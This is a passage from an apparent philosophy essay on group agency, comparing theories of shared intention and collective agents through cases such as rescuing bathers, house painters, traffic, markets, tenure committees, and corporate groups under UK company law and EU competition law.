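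Discussion may also help, though Moen's work gives reasons both for and against thinking so. *Redundant Group Agency* argues that discussion would not make the party's members honest. Even if B learned that an honest vote would not lead to emissions cuts, he might still deny the science in case his colleagues changed their minds or had lied to him. But *Collectivizing Public Reason* (Moen 2024) defends a deliberative procedure for groups that have to give public reasons, arguing that it gives members an incentive to share information. This concedes nothing about group agency, because Moen attributes the results of deliberation to the individuals who bargain in it. Still, the more information members share, the less reason there is to fear that a group's views will contradict facts that all of them know.

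### Consistent attitudes or irreducible ones?

Moen distinguishes a weak requirement that a group's attitudes be consistent and a strong requirement that the group itself control how it forms them, independently of its members. He argues that strategic voting undermines the strong requirement but accepts that it leaves consistency intact. Ben and Carla's false votes remove the contradiction that their honest votes would have created. So whether the tenure committee is an agent depends on which requirement belongs in the functional criterion.

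List and Pettit's definition of an agent doesn't require beliefs that the members reject. If it did, a committee would count as an agent on a day when its majorities clashed and stop being one the next day, when everybody agreed, even though it worked the same way on both days. A realist might answer that only the capacity to depart from the members' views has to be permanent. But that capacity matters because it keeps the group consistent in situations that have not yet arisen, and situational robustness already requires such consistency.

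The theorem bears most directly on the criterion here, because a committee that takes a majority vote on every question and has no way of resolving contradictions is consistent only by luck. It also needs something like a rule that its votes on the premises settle the conclusion, a chair with a casting vote, a second round of discussion, or members who foresee contradictions and vote to avoid them. Some of these arrangements lead the group to hold views that its members reject, which is strong evidence that it is doing more than adding up its members' votes. Others never do, but all of them can give the group attitudes that stay consistent as circumstances change.

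Under the weaker requirement, a group can be an agent even if all its attitudes match its members', so its agency alone does not prove that we need to mention it. An eliminativist can describe the tenure decision by listing what Ada, Ben and Carla believed and wanted, and the rules they voted under. The list has to include the rules because the premise-based procedure gives Ben his reason for lying about the research, but Moen can treat them as part of Ben's surroundings. Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson have argued that explanations at different levels can each supply information the other lacks. We should ask about Ben to find out why the committee called a good researcher bad, but we can learn more from its rules and past decisions about whether it will treat next year's candidate the same way after he has left.

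In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, Moen (2023) extends his argument to blame and holds that members who control a group's attitudes are responsible for what it does. That seems correct for Ben's lie, but it does not settle what the candidate can ask of the committee. If the lie comes to light, Ben can apologise and withdraw his vote, but he cannot reopen her case on his own, so she has to take her complaint to the committee or to the university that set it up.

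## Rescuers, house painters and drivers: informal groups and shared intention

A tenure committee gets its members and its rules from a university. Many groups form with no such help, because several people decide to do something together or merely find themselves doing it at the same time, and they often break up within the hour. Theories of group agency disagree about four small cases:

- A swimmer is struggling off a beach. Nobody can or will go out alone, but the bathers see that a human chain would reach far enough, so they link arms and wade in.
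- John and Jane agree to paint their house together.
- An ambulance tries to cross a city, and traffic blocks it on every street it tries.
- Buyers and sellers of oranges haggle until they reach a price at which supply matches demand. When a frost ruins half the crop, they soon reach a new one.

### Acting together and acting side by side

John Searle imagines people scattered around a park who all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain, taking care not to collide. He then imagines dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, though nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them run. Searle concludes that the groups differ in what their members intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses this pair of cases to introduce the debate about *collective intentionality*, the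 capacity of several people to share intentions and other attitudes.

*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) describes a similar contrast that the psychologist Michael Tomasello draws between species. Wild chimpanzees coordinate their positions when they hunt monkeys, but after a kill each tries to grab the whole carcass, and the most dominant usually gets the largest share. Tomasello infers that each chimpanzee was hunting for itself. In experiments also run with chimpanzees, human infants can work with a partner towards a common goal.

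Like the picnickers and the chimpanzees, the drivers and the traders don't intend to do anything together. Each driver reacts to the car in front, and each trader to the last offer. Some philosophers think that people can do something jointly without intending to, as when millions of polluters damage the environment as a side effect of their own projects. If so, the drivers may jointly block the ambulance without sharing an intention to block it. The painters and the bathers do share an intention, but theorists disagree about what that involves.

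### What binds John to Jane?

On Michael Bratman's theory, John and Jane share an intention because their plans interlock. Each intends that the two of them paint the house. Each must also intend that their more detailed plans *mesh*, so that both can carry them out, because John may plan to paint the house green all over and Jane to paint it purple all over. Even if both happened to choose green, they would not be cooperating in Bratman's sense if neither would have given way over the colour.

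On this account, John is bound by his own intention. It is irrational to intend an end and adopt plans that defeat it, and once John intends to fit in with Jane's plans, insisting on green would defeat something he intends. The two don't need the same reasons, so John may hope to sell the house while Jane hopes to grow old in it. Bratman doesn't need a further agent either. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* explains that he gives shared intention the role in joint action that an individual's intention has in individual action. He aims to find a structure within the group that can play this role without the group itself doing the intending.

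Margaret Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that accounts built from personal intentions have difficulty explaining two features of shared intention. First, a shared intention can outlast the personal ones. Suppose that halfway through painting the house, John and Jane each privately decide to give up. Gilbert thinks they still share the intention to finish, although neither personally intends to. Second, she thinks that sharing an intention creates obligations. If John goes fishing instead of painting, he has wronged Jane, and she is entitled to tell him so. Gilbert explains both features by a *joint commitment*, which John and Jane create by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together. Neither can then cancel it without the other's agreement.

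Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, sees the appeal of the first point but rejects it, because only the commitment that John and Jane made to each other seems to survive the private change of heart. That seems right. Predicting whether they will finish the house requires knowing that both have given up, and judging whether John owes Jane an apology requires knowing what they agreed. Gilbert's rule about cancelling may also be too strict, since a bather who gets cramp can surely leave the chain without asking everyone's permission, though he should warn the others.

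Gilbert calls people with a joint commitment a *plural subject*, but she denies that she means an entity over and above the people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, the phrase is arguably best read as a claim about the special rights and obligations participants have towards each other.

Searle, by contrast, locates collective intention entirely in individual minds. He holds that each bather has a *we-intention*, expressed as "we are saving the swimmer", and that this attitude does not reduce to ordinary intentions and beliefs. He argues against an early theory by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, on which someone intends to act with others if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle imagines a class of business graduates who all believe Adam Smith's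 theory of the invisible hand. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests. The graduates seem to meet the theory's conditions, but they compete instead of cooperating. A theorist who adds cooperation to what each graduate intends assumes what the theory was meant to explain.

The example of the graduates shows why a market, such as the one in oranges, is not a joint action even when its traders are public-spirited. But Searle says little about what connects one participant in a joint action to another. On his theory, a we-intention depends on nothing outside the person who has it, so a man can we-intend to push a stalled car with a stranger who is only stretching his calves, or with someone he is hallucinating. If one bather we-intends a chain and another we-intends a raft, they have no shared plan, and Searle doesn't say how their intentions would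 have to fit together for them to have one. He firmly rejects group minds, so for him the chain is not an agent in addition to the bathers.

Tuomela's later theory does yield one. He distinguishes acting as a private person from acting in the *we-mode*, as a member and for the group's reasons. A group's *ethos* is the set of central features, usually tied to action, that make it the group it is. For John and Jane, the ethos is painting the house. Members collectively accept the ethos, and they give the group any further view by collectively accepting it for the group. If Jean joins and John later leaves, the same group continues with Jane and Jean. John and Jane can also run a book club and a band, which makes three groups with the same two members.

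Tuomela calls the painting pair a group agent because John, Jane and others take the two to form one. He considers this agent partly fictitious, since it has no brain and so no real intentions of its own, but he thinks it has real causal powers because people behave differently when they act as its members. His use of "group agent" is therefore less demanding than that of List and Pettit, who require the group to have attitudes of its own.

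Frederick Stoutland argues in *The Ontology of Social Agency* (2008) that informal groups can literally be agents. When two people lift a board into place, he holds, a single act occurs that neither of them performed, so the pair must have performed it. He calls such pairs *plural agents*. They come into being just by doing something jointly and usually don't outlast it, whereas *collective agents* such as a senate have a history and typically have offices that give some members authority to speak for the whole. Stoutland also argues that every intention refers to the person who has it, so John and Jane cannot each have an intention with the same content. If they paint a house together, the pair must therefore be the single subject that intends to paint it.

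Bratman can reply that people intend *that* things happen as well as intending *to* do them, so John and Jane can each intend that the two of them paint the house. Even if the board was lifted only once, more than one agent may have lifted it. Kirk Ludwig proposes reading sentences about joint action as describing one event with several agents. This explains the lifting of the board and the bathers' rescue more simply than Stoutland does.

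An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that shared intention and group agency are different. A graduate student in the United States takes up rocket research because the government has increased physics funding to win the space race. He contributes to the country's goal without caring about it, because he only wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage. He can therefore work within a group agent without the commitment to a joint project that shared intention requires. The reverse may also be possible, in which case the bathers could be fully committed to saving the swimmer without forming an agent.

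### Why Pettit excludes all four

Pettit takes this view of the bathers. In his version, everybody can see that a child is in danger, that everyone wants to save it, that nobody will do so alone, and that a chain would work. *Five elements of group agency* accepts that they then act together, and even that we can ascribe beliefs and intentions to the group in that situation. But Pettit argues that nothing about the group's organisation determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and had seen the child on a crumbling cliff edge. We could guess what such helpful people would do, but that would be a prediction about the individuals rather than the group. They have a plan but lack "a plan, as it were, for making plans". A lifeboat crew, by contrast, has drills and a coxswain, which largely determine what it would do if the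 engine failed.

The same reasoning excludes John and Jane if painting the house is all they have agreed on. If the shop runs out of the paint they wanted, they will have to work out a new plan. They would come closer to group agency if they had agreed in advance that John chooses the colours, Jane controls the budget, and her sister settles any disagreements.

The traffic and the market are harder to exclude on these grounds, because they look more robust than the chain. The traffic blocks the ambulance whichever way the ambulance turns. The market still matches supply to demand after a frost, a dock strike or a sudden craze, and even after every trader has been replaced. An observer who knew nothing about people might well think that both the traffic and the market were pursuing goals.

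In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit answers with a dilemma about behavioural evidence. When people reliably produce a result between them, either their separate aims explain the pattern or they don't. If each driver simply wants to get home and moves into any gap that opens, those aims explain the pattern, and there is no need to posit a group agent. If the drivers instead abandon their errands and turn down side streets to get in the ambulance's way, their separate aims no longer explain what they do. Pettit thinks that only commitments to follow a common voice could explain it, and those commitments are the conversability he demands as evidence.

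The second half of the dilemma assumes that a common voice is the only alternative, but a flock of birds could coordinate without one. If each bird moves towards food and stays close to its neighbours, the flock can forage across varied country as if it were one animal. Pettit considers whether people could unknowingly form a group agent in this way. He assumes that they could not, because we treat whatever we contribute to a group as something we can in principle answer for, not as a reflex. That is how we regard our actions, but it doesn't prove that no such mechanism could ever coordinate us. The dilemma is still a sensible rule of evidence. Anyone who claims that the drivers form an agent needs to explain what coordinates them, and the drivers' wish to get home explains most traffic very well.

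Moen can object to the first half that if the drivers' aims rule out an agent in the traffic, the aims of Ada, Ben and Carla rule one out on the tenure committee. But Ben, unlike a driver, can't pursue his own aim without keeping track of what the group thinks. He lies about the candidate's research because he knows that the committee will treat its finding as settled and act on it.

Spiegel would not accept that this difference creates an agent. She argues that a company, like a hunting party, consists of individuals who synchronise their behaviour, and that talk of group agents is a convenient abbreviation. She compares such talk to thermodynamics, which is simpler to use than statistical mechanics but reduces to it entirely. The comparison does not help her much, because physicists who explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules still believe the gas has one. A complete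 account of a company in terms of its staff would likewise leave open whether the company is an agent.

### Groups that keep themselves going

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, starts from a different view of agency, the *enactive* approach in cognitive science, which models agents on living things. On this view, an agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings, and must act on those surroundings according to goals or norms. It does not need beliefs or desires, so bacteria and plants count as agents, including the sunflower that Pettit excluded. Lewis-Martin thinks philosophers have neglected the first requirement, and he gives two conditions for a group to be an individual.

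A system has *operational closure* if its processes produce and sustain one another. If process A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A, the three form an operationally closed system. A plant's roots, stem and leaves sustain each other in this way. The sun also sustains the plant, but the plant doesn't sustain the sun, so the sun is part of the plant's environment.

A system is *precarious* if each of its processes would stop or run down without the others. This excludes crystals, which grow by a self-sustaining reaction but then persist without further activity. A university meets both conditions. Lecturers need students to teach and administrators to pay them, students need somebody to enrol them, and if any of these activities stopped, the others would soon begin to fail.

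This approach has an advantage over Tuomela's in large organisations. Most of a company's staff may never have thought about its ethos, let alone accepted it, and some know only their own task. Much of the work is done by machines, which cannot accept an ethos. Lewis-Martin can count the warehouse software and the self-service tills as parts of the company because he considers only what they do to keep it going.

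It also divides the small cases in an unusual way. If John hurts his back, Jane can go on painting, so neither's work sustains the other's and the pair is not an agent. Suppose instead that they start a house-painting business in which John finds the customers and Jane does the painting. Jane has nothing to paint unless John finds customers, and John's bookings bring in no money unless Jane does the work. The business meets both conditions, and either of them could leave and hire a replacement. But if John leaves and Jane takes over his work herself, the group agent disappears and only Jane is left.

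The bathers, on the other hand, are an agent while the chain lasts. If somebody in the middle loses strength, the chain breaks and the people further out are in danger. They are also plainly trying to save the swimmer. Lewis-Martin therefore thinks List and Pettit were wrong to exclude them.

The contrast between the bathers and the painters depends too much on the details of the task. Suppose the house is tall, and John holds the ladder while Jane paints. If he lets go, she has to climb down, and if she stops, he has no reason to hold it. They now depend on each other much as the partners in the business do. It would be odd if they were a group agent while they painted the upstairs windows and stopped being one when they reached the ground floor. The chain is not obviously closed either, because the bather nearest the beach can stay on her feet whatever happens further out. She would lose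 her reason for standing there if the others gave up, but Jane might equally lose her reason for painting if John left.

Gridlock raises a further difficulty because it seems to have both closure and precariousness. Four queues around a city block can each stop the next from moving, with the fourth blocking the first. The gridlock continues as cars leave and others join, but if one queue clears, the others soon follow. Buyers and sellers also sustain each other, since neither would turn up at a market without the other. Lewis-Martin treats talk of what the market demands as a metaphor, and he could exclude both cases because they have no goals. But the exclusion would then depend on the requirement of a goal, and we would still need some way to tell the market's apparent goal from the bathers' real one. Pettit's questions about what organises the group address this directly.

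### Does an agent have to last?

List and Pettit deny that the bathers have "a single system of belief and desire", and conclude that we cannot predict what the group will do. Lewis-Martin objects that this relies on an arbitrary idea of persistence. Agents exist on different timescales, so the bathers may have been an agent in the water even though they went home afterwards.

He is right that any minimum lifespan would be arbitrary. A jury may sit for one afternoon, and some insects live for only a day. Parts of *Group Agency* are also open to the objection, such as the claim that a group agent must be "identifiable over time by the way its beliefs and desires evolve". But Pettit's later version, in *Five elements of group agency*, avoids it by explicitly allowing that a group agent may not survive long enough to update its attitudes. The test is situational robustness, which doesn't depend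 on how long the group lasts. A firm that hires staff and adopts procedures on Monday can pass this test even if it burns down on Tuesday, and bathers who stood in the sea for six hours could still fail it.

A better objection is that Pettit requires a group to cope with "a significant variety of situations" but leaves it to intuition what counts as significant. His robot is an agent although it can only set objects upright on a table. The bathers can cope with some variety too. If the current carries the swimmer to the left, the chain bends, and if somebody tires, the people on either side close the gap. It is unclear why the situations on a table top are varied enough to make the robot an agent when those in a stretch of sea are not varied enough for the bathers.

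The answer must be that something in the robot selects its next movement, while the bathers each adjust separately. That is plausible for a chain of strangers who take their cue from their neighbours. But suppose a woman on the rocks can see the swimmer better than anyone else and starts shouting directions, which the bathers all follow. The group then has a spokesperson whose directions determine what it does next, roughly as Hobbes described. If she would also have sent them for the raft or called them back from a rip current, Pettit's questions about other situations begin to have answers. He might still prefer to say that she is the only agent and the bathers are carrying out her decisions. But if they chose her and could overrule her, his test would come close to counting the group as an agent, even if it soon broke up. The original chain therefore fails because it has no settled way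 to decide, rather than because it is short-lived.

### What informal groups keep

The table applies each theory to all four cases, including some that its author did not discuss.

| Theory | Rescuers | Painters | Traffic | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Shared intention if their plans mesh; no further agent | Shared intention if their plans mesh; no further agent | Nothing shared | Nothing shared |
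| Gilbert | Joint commitment if all openly show readiness; no separate entity | Joint commitment; no separate entity | No joint commitment | No joint commitment |
| Searle | We-intentions; no further agent | We-intentions; no further agent | Separate intentions | Separate intentions |
| Tuomela | Group agent, partly fictitious | Group agent, partly fictitious | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Stoutland | Plural agent | Plural agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
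| Pettit | Joint action; not an agent | Joint action; not an agent | Drivers' own aims explain it | Traders' own aims explain it |
| Lewis-Martin | Agent while the chain lasts | Not an agent until they form a business | Not an agent, if it has no goal | Not an agent; a metaphor |

Even if the bathers are not an agent, they differ from the picnickers because they share an intention, which explains things that their separate wishes do not. Roelofs places such groups between mere collections of people and full agents, and calls them "quasi-agential". People can all want the same thing and know how to get it without acting together. For example, five friends may each stay at home because none of them knows that the others also want to go out. A group with joint beliefs and desires has to be able to share what its members think, settle on one way of proceeding, and get them to accept individual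 sacrifices. The bathers do all three in under a minute. The drivers may all want the ambulance to get through but fail to clear a path, because they can't agree who should move where, or because each would prefer somebody else to give up a place in the queue.

Members of such a group also have obligations to each other. A bather who lets go to take a photograph lets down the people beside him, whether we explain this by Gilbert's joint commitment or by an ordinary duty not to endanger people who rely on us. Nobody has a comparable complaint against a trader who stops selling oranges and goes home.

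If things go wrong, responsibility falls on individuals. Lewis-Martin says the same about groups of friends who commit a crime, since a court can work out what each friend did and how culpable each was. He thinks a group agent must also answer for its conduct, and that its members may sometimes deserve milder treatment because the group put pressure on them. This fits awkwardly with his verdict on the bathers. If they carelessly drop the swimmer, an investigator can ask who let go and who failed to call for help. By then there is no group left to fine or reform, and it would be strange to excuse anyone because of pressure from the chain. The drivers share no project, but one who saw the ambulance and could have pulled over is still to blame for not doing so.

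Informal groups can also found more durable ones. Shared intention offers at least part of an answer to Townsend's puzzle about how people could become a group agent without already being one. This is because, as Roelofs points out, people need only the most basic kind of joint agency to set up hierarchies and procedures together. When John and Jane start their business, each can intend that they start it, and as two people with a shared plan they can agree who will find the customers, who will paint, and how they will settle disputes.

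## Companies and their subsidiaries: where the legal person and the agent come apart

Once John and Jane register their painting business, the law treats it as a person. But registration takes only a few forms and a fee, and a company can exist in law with one member, no staff, or a board that merely signs what another company sends it. The number of registered companies can therefore be very different from the number of groups behind them that count as agents under a functional criterion.

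### French and the large company

In a large company, the legal person and the agent are usually the same. The philosopher Peter French gave an early account of why in his 1979 article *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. He argued that a company has a *corporate internal decision structure* with two parts. One is an organisation chart, which sets out who reports to whom and which post may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own, based on whether the right people followed the right procedure and whether the result fits company policy. French compared the chart to a grammar and the rules to a logic.

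French's example is an imagined decision by Gulf Oil to join a uranium cartel. Three executives must decide, using reports from their subordinates that include legal opinions, financial forecasts and contingency plans. Some of the people who wrote these reports may have had private motives, but colleagues have revised the reports so often that little of those motives survives. The executives then vote. Gulf's procedures authorise them to decide this way, so French says we can redescribe "three people voted" as "Gulf decided to join". If one of them voted yes because he had taken a bribe, that was his reason and not Gulf's. Gulf's reason is the policy that joining serves, such as keeping the price of uranium high.

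These parts match List and Pettit's definition of an agent quite well. The reports represent how things stand, the policies specify what the company wants, and the chain of command turns both into action. But French relied heavily on official structure, and the philosopher John Danley objected that companies often don't make decisions in the way their charts suggest. A board may meet only to approve what two executives have already agreed. The rule about policy causes more trouble. If an act belongs to a company only when it fits company policy, a firm whose handbook forbids price-fixing can never fix prices, even if many of its sales managers do so with their superiors' approval. The obvious repair is to look for the policy that staff actually follow. This turns French's account into a functional criterion, and applying it requires evidence of how staff behave as well as what the handbook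 says.

Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, counts companies as agents alongside clubs, churches and political parties. He thinks companies differ from partnerships mainly in having *asset lock-in*: shareholders who want to leave can sell their shares but cannot take their money out of the business. This probably makes it easier for a company to be an agent, because a firm can hardly plan a ten-year shipbuilding programme if any investor might take back their share of its assets within a year.

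Lewis-Martin offers strikes as evidence that a company's goals are its own. If the employees wanted what the company wanted, he argues, most of them could never strike. Strikes do show that a company's goals can differ from those of most of its employees, but a sceptic can reply that the goals belong to the directors, who aren't expected to strike. French's example of the three executives answers this better, because Gulf's decision procedure can commit it to a policy for reasons that none of them personally holds.

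### Mr Salomon's boots

Aron Salomon made boots in the East End of London. In 1892 he sold his business to a company he had set up for the purpose. The law required seven members, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he took about 20,000. The company paid him partly in debentures, loans secured on its property, which put him ahead of its ordinary creditors. The business soon failed. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts, and the Court of Appeal largely agreed. In November 1896, in *Salomon v A. Salomon and Company, Limited*, the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. It held that the Companies Act 1862 allowed a trader to sell his business to a company consisting only of himself and six relatives, even if his purpose was to limit his liability and gain priority over other creditors.

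Lord Halsbury told the House of Lords that perhaps the only question in the case was whether the company was "a company at all", which he took to depend on the statute. Skrine's *same but different*, a law firm's commentary on the case, quotes his complaint that the appeal judges had never accepted "the proposition that the company has a real existence". Halsbury meant that the company existed under the statute, which is a much weaker claim than group-agent realism. In his view, even if six of the members had been trustees for the seventh, the statute would have made them all shareholders. Evidence about who really ran the business could not have changed whether it was a company.

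A functional criterion requires that evidence. If Salomon's relatives signed whatever he put in front of them, the company had only his views, along with a spokesperson and people to carry out the work. Pettit says such an arrangement may be better described as a dictator than as a group agent. If his sons could outvote him on what leather to buy, the company was at least on the way to being a group agent.

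Since 1992 British law has allowed private companies with a single member, so an owner no longer needs even relatives as fellow shareholders. Consider a consultant who is the only shareholder, director and employee of her company. She may carefully separate her own money from the company's, keeping different bank accounts and refusing to pay for her holiday from company funds. But she is still the only agent, and there is no group. The law has good reason to treat the company as a separate person anyway, because a supplier who reads its name on an order knows who owes him the money without having to find out how the consultant makes decisions.

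Registration gave Salomon new powers, but it didn't give him a second decision-maker. Lasagni (2022), in *On What Makes a Social Group a Group Agent*, illustrates the difference between having powers and making decisions with a photography contest. A museum appoints four experts to a committee, fixes its procedure and chooses its spokesperson. Another group of experts forms a similar committee for fun, agreeing on its own procedure and electing its own spokesperson. Both committees can pick and announce a winner, but only the first can do so on the museum's behalf, because that power comes from outside the committee. Lasagni thinks List and Pettit pay too little attention to such outside sources, which she regards as essential to what the group is.

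The contrast applies to companies. A registered tenants' association and an unregistered one may make decisions in exactly the same way, but only the registered one can sign a lease in its own name. If the question is who decides, whether that power is essential to the association matters less than Lasagni suggests. But the power does affect what the association can sensibly decide, since there is little point in resolving to buy a building it cannot own.

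### Thirty ships and thirty companies

Shipowners commonly place each ship in a separate company, so that a disaster to one does not put the others at risk. Suppose a parent company owns thirty ships this way, through subsidiaries that have the same two directors and no employees. An office at the parent hires the crews, negotiates with customers and decides which ships to scrap. There are thirty-one legal persons but, by the functional criterion, only one agent. The subsidiaries resemble Peacocke's puppet because what they do depends entirely on a system somewhere else.

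Suppose instead that the parent owns a brewery, a chain of opticians and a bus company. Each has its own managers, who set prices and make plans, while the parent collects the dividends and replaces the managers if profits fall. Someone who wanted to predict bus fares would study the bus company. Here the subsidiaries look like agents, and the parent may be another, with goals about returns on capital but none about bus routes.

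Most corporate groups are somewhere between these two. How a group treats conflict between its companies is useful evidence of where it falls. The philosopher Carol Rovane, whose theory Lewis-Martin discusses, holds that a single agent exists wherever there is a commitment to meeting the standards of rationality that apply to an individual. These include resolving conflicting beliefs, accepting what one's beliefs imply, and putting one's preferences in order. When two subsidiaries bid against each other for the same contract, they are behaving as parts of one agent if headquarters treats this as a blunder, and as two agents if headquarters is content to let the better bid win.

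Lewis-Martin objects that a commitment to rationality cannot distinguish a group's real members from interested outsiders, such as someone who urges friends to vote for a party. The objection is fair for parties but less serious for subsidiaries. The bus company clearly belongs to the parent, and Rovane's standard directly addresses the remaining question of whether the two make decisions together.

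Lasagni adopts the philosopher Katherine Ritchie's view that a group is a structure of related positions, which can be filled by people or by other groups, as football teams fill the places in a league. A subsidiary could likewise be an agent itself and also hold a position in a larger agent. The bus company might decide its own fares and timetable while the parent decides whether it may borrow. Whether the subsidiary or the larger group acted would then depend on the decision in question.

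### Two companies with one board

Companies can also share all their people without either owning the other. Suppose five siblings are the only shareholders and directors of two property companies, Northwall and Southwall, which have no staff. A solicitor buys a field at auction for a client she won't name. The siblings know that the client was Northwall, because they made the decision at a Northwall meeting. An outsider would see the same five people giving the same instructions whichever company they were acting for.

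The siblings' companies resemble the two committees with identical members that Strohmaier uses against interpretivism. His reasoning has four steps:

1. If interpretivism is true, any difference between the attitudes of two groups must show in their outward behaviour, or in behaviour that they could be brought to display.
2. If two groups consist of exactly the same people, whatever those people do to the outside world is the outward behaviour of both groups.
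3. Two such groups can still have different intentions, since the members know which group decided what.
4. Some differences in attitude therefore cannot be found in outward behaviour, and interpretivism is false.

An interpretivist can easily answer the Northwall case, because the buyer's name will eventually appear on the deed. Strohmaier's committees leave no such evidence, since they cease to exist as soon as they form their intentions. The coin toss in his example also rules out a second reply, that somebody could have interrupted the meeting just before the decision and asked what each committee was about to intend. Because the coin settles the matter, that question has no answer until the committees are gone.

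Strohmaier points out that the two committees have different duties, and one thing cannot both have a duty and lack it. This counts against the reply an interpretivist might make, that there is only one committee. Denying that the committees have intentions is also hard, since they are ordinary, rational and capable of speech.

Real companies differ from his committees at the second step. Strohmaier stipulates that the committees consist only of their members, but he allows that factories, contracts and computer systems may be part of a company such as Ford. If so, two companies with one board seldom coincide completely. Northwall, for example, has a mortgage and a building site, while Southwall has a barn. The argument works only against a theory meant to cover every possible group, as interpretivism is. The argument gives no reason to distrust outward evidence about companies that trade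 under their own names.

Strohmaier's point about duties also doesn't show that there are two agents. Different duties show only that there are two committees, just as different debts show only that there are two companies. For there to be two agents, the siblings have to keep two sets of plans. Suppose they refuse to sell Southwall's farmland to a developer, because Southwall exists to preserve the family's fields, but accept the same kind of offer for Northwall's land. They are then running two agents. If they instead treat both companies as one pot of money and choose which company's name to use on their accountant's advice, they are running one agent.

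A functionalist still has to explain what makes an intention Northwall's. Strohmaier suggests that the state that realises the intention might need a causal connection to the group's representation of itself. In a company, the heading on the minutes could supply this connection, as long as the directors have that company in mind when they vote. He admits that the requirement would look contrived without independent support. The limits on what a company can do provide some of that support. Northwall can spend only its own money and build only where it has permission, so directors who lost track of which company they were deciding for would soon make plans that Northwall could not carry out.

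### Where a company ends

Once we know how many agents there are, we still have to decide what belongs to each. Lewis-Martin's closure test, on which a system consists of processes that sustain one another, sensibly places much of a company's surroundings outside it. Property law and private ownership make a corporation possible, as sunlight does a plant, but they would still exist if it went bankrupt. Minimum-wage laws and the threat of union action are outside constraints on what it does.

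Customers are a harder case. Lewis-Martin says that a business needs its customers but that they are not part of it. Yet he counts students as part of a university, and a supermarket and its shoppers depend on each other much as lecturers and students do. The shoppers' money pays for the stock, and the stock brings in the shoppers. He could reply that their shopping does not depend on the shop, because they would go elsewhere if it closed. But many students could transfer to another university, and customers in a remote village with one shop could not go elsewhere. His reply would also suggest that the villagers became part of the shop when its last competitor closed, which would be strange.

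Suppliers raise the opposite problem, because two plainly separate companies can depend on each other completely. A factory might make seats for only one carmaker, which buys its seats nowhere else. If either stopped work, the other would stop within days. They seem to count as one system under the closure test, although they spend weeks every year arguing over the price of a seat, each seeking a better deal at the other's expense. The arguing is good evidence that they are two agents, but the closure test doesn't take it into account.

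The test sometimes identifies which contractors are part of a company better than the payroll does. A courier may be self-employed on paper while he wears the company's uniform, follows the route on its app and has no other source of work. The company depends on his deliveries and keeps him making them, so the test includes him. It excludes an accountant who does the company's tax return in April along with those of forty other clients. The test does not settle whether a courier who switches between three rival apps in an evening is part of any of the companies.

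The test is most appealing when applied to machines. Software that reorders milk is part of the company for the same reason that the work of the clerk who used to do it was. Self-service tills are less simple, because customers do the cashier's work. A shopper does the company's work for the two minutes she spends scanning her groceries, but not when she cooks them at home. This suggests that the test sorts processes rather than people, so one person can take part in some processes that belong to the company and others that do not.

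Pettit's emphasis on members who act on the group's word suggests another way to decide what is part of a company. A warehouse worker, a tied courier and the reordering software all do what the company decides, within limits, while the seat factory supplies only what it has agreed to sell and a shopper does as she likes. This test handles suppliers better than closure does, but neither test settles the case of franchises. The owner of a fast-food franchise may have to follow a detailed manual on everything from uniforms to frying times, yet she hires her own staff, bears her own losses and can sue the franchisor. She is part of the company in how she prepares the food but not in how she sets wages. There may be no further fact about whether she is part of the company.

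### One undertaking, several companies

Courts sometimes have to decide such questions anyway, and European Union competition law has a rule for doing so. The EU treaties forbid anticompetitive agreements between *undertakings*. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defines an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status, and treats it as a single economic unit even if it consists of several persons in law. In *Hydrotherm* (1984), the court treated an Italian engineer and the firms he controlled as one undertaking.

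Companies that form a single unit cannot form a cartel with one another. When a Dutch wholesaler complained that Parker Pen had told its subsidiaries to sell only in their own countries, the Court held in *Viho* (1996) that there was no agreement between undertakings, because the subsidiaries had no freedom to decide how they behaved on the market and merely carried out Parker's instructions.

By the same reasoning, a parent company is answerable for what its subsidiary does if it exercised *decisive influence* over the subsidiary's conduct on the market. This means that the subsidiary followed the parent's instructions in all material respects instead of deciding its conduct independently. The judges consider the economic, organisational and legal links between the two companies. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, normally has to prove that the parent exercised such influence,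 not just that it could have.

*Akzo Nobel* (2009) settled how parent liability works when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares. The Commission had fined the Dutch chemicals group about €21 million because several of its subsidiaries had joined a cartel in choline chloride, an additive for animal feed. It held the parent company jointly liable without showing that the parent had taken part. The Court upheld the decision. It said that a parent with full ownership is presumed to exercise decisive influence over the subsidiary unless it produces evidence that the subsidiary acted independently. Akzo Nobel wanted the inquiry limited to commercial policy in a narrow sense, such as prices and distribution, but the Court said it must cover all the links between the companies.

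The presumption is a clever compromise between a formal criterion, ownership, and a functional one, control. Anyone can look up who owns a company's shares, and ownership is decent evidence of control, so the Commission starts from ownership and leaves the parent to disprove control. In practice parents have rarely managed it. That result would be right for the fleet of thirty ships. But the owner of the brewery, the opticians and the bus company might be held to control them even if it really left their managers alone, because evidence that head office did not interfere is difficult to collect.

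*Sumal* (2021) extended liability in the other direction, from parent to subsidiary. In 2016 the Commission had fined the German manufacturer Daimler more than €1 billion for its part in a truck makers' cartel. Sumal, a Spanish firm that had acquired two Mercedes trucks in the late 1990s, claimed about €22,000 in damages from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary. A court in Barcelona dismissed the claim because the Commission's decision did not name the subsidiary. The Court of Justice held that a victim may sue a subsidiary if it belonged to the same economic unit as the parent and its own business had a specific connection with the infringement. Selling the trucks whose prices the parent had fixed would normally be a sufficient connection.

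That second condition matters because, as the Court explained, a parent with varied businesses may belong to several economic units at once, each combining the parent with different subsidiaries. So a subsidiary that sold the group's kitchen equipment would not have to pay for a cartel in trucks.

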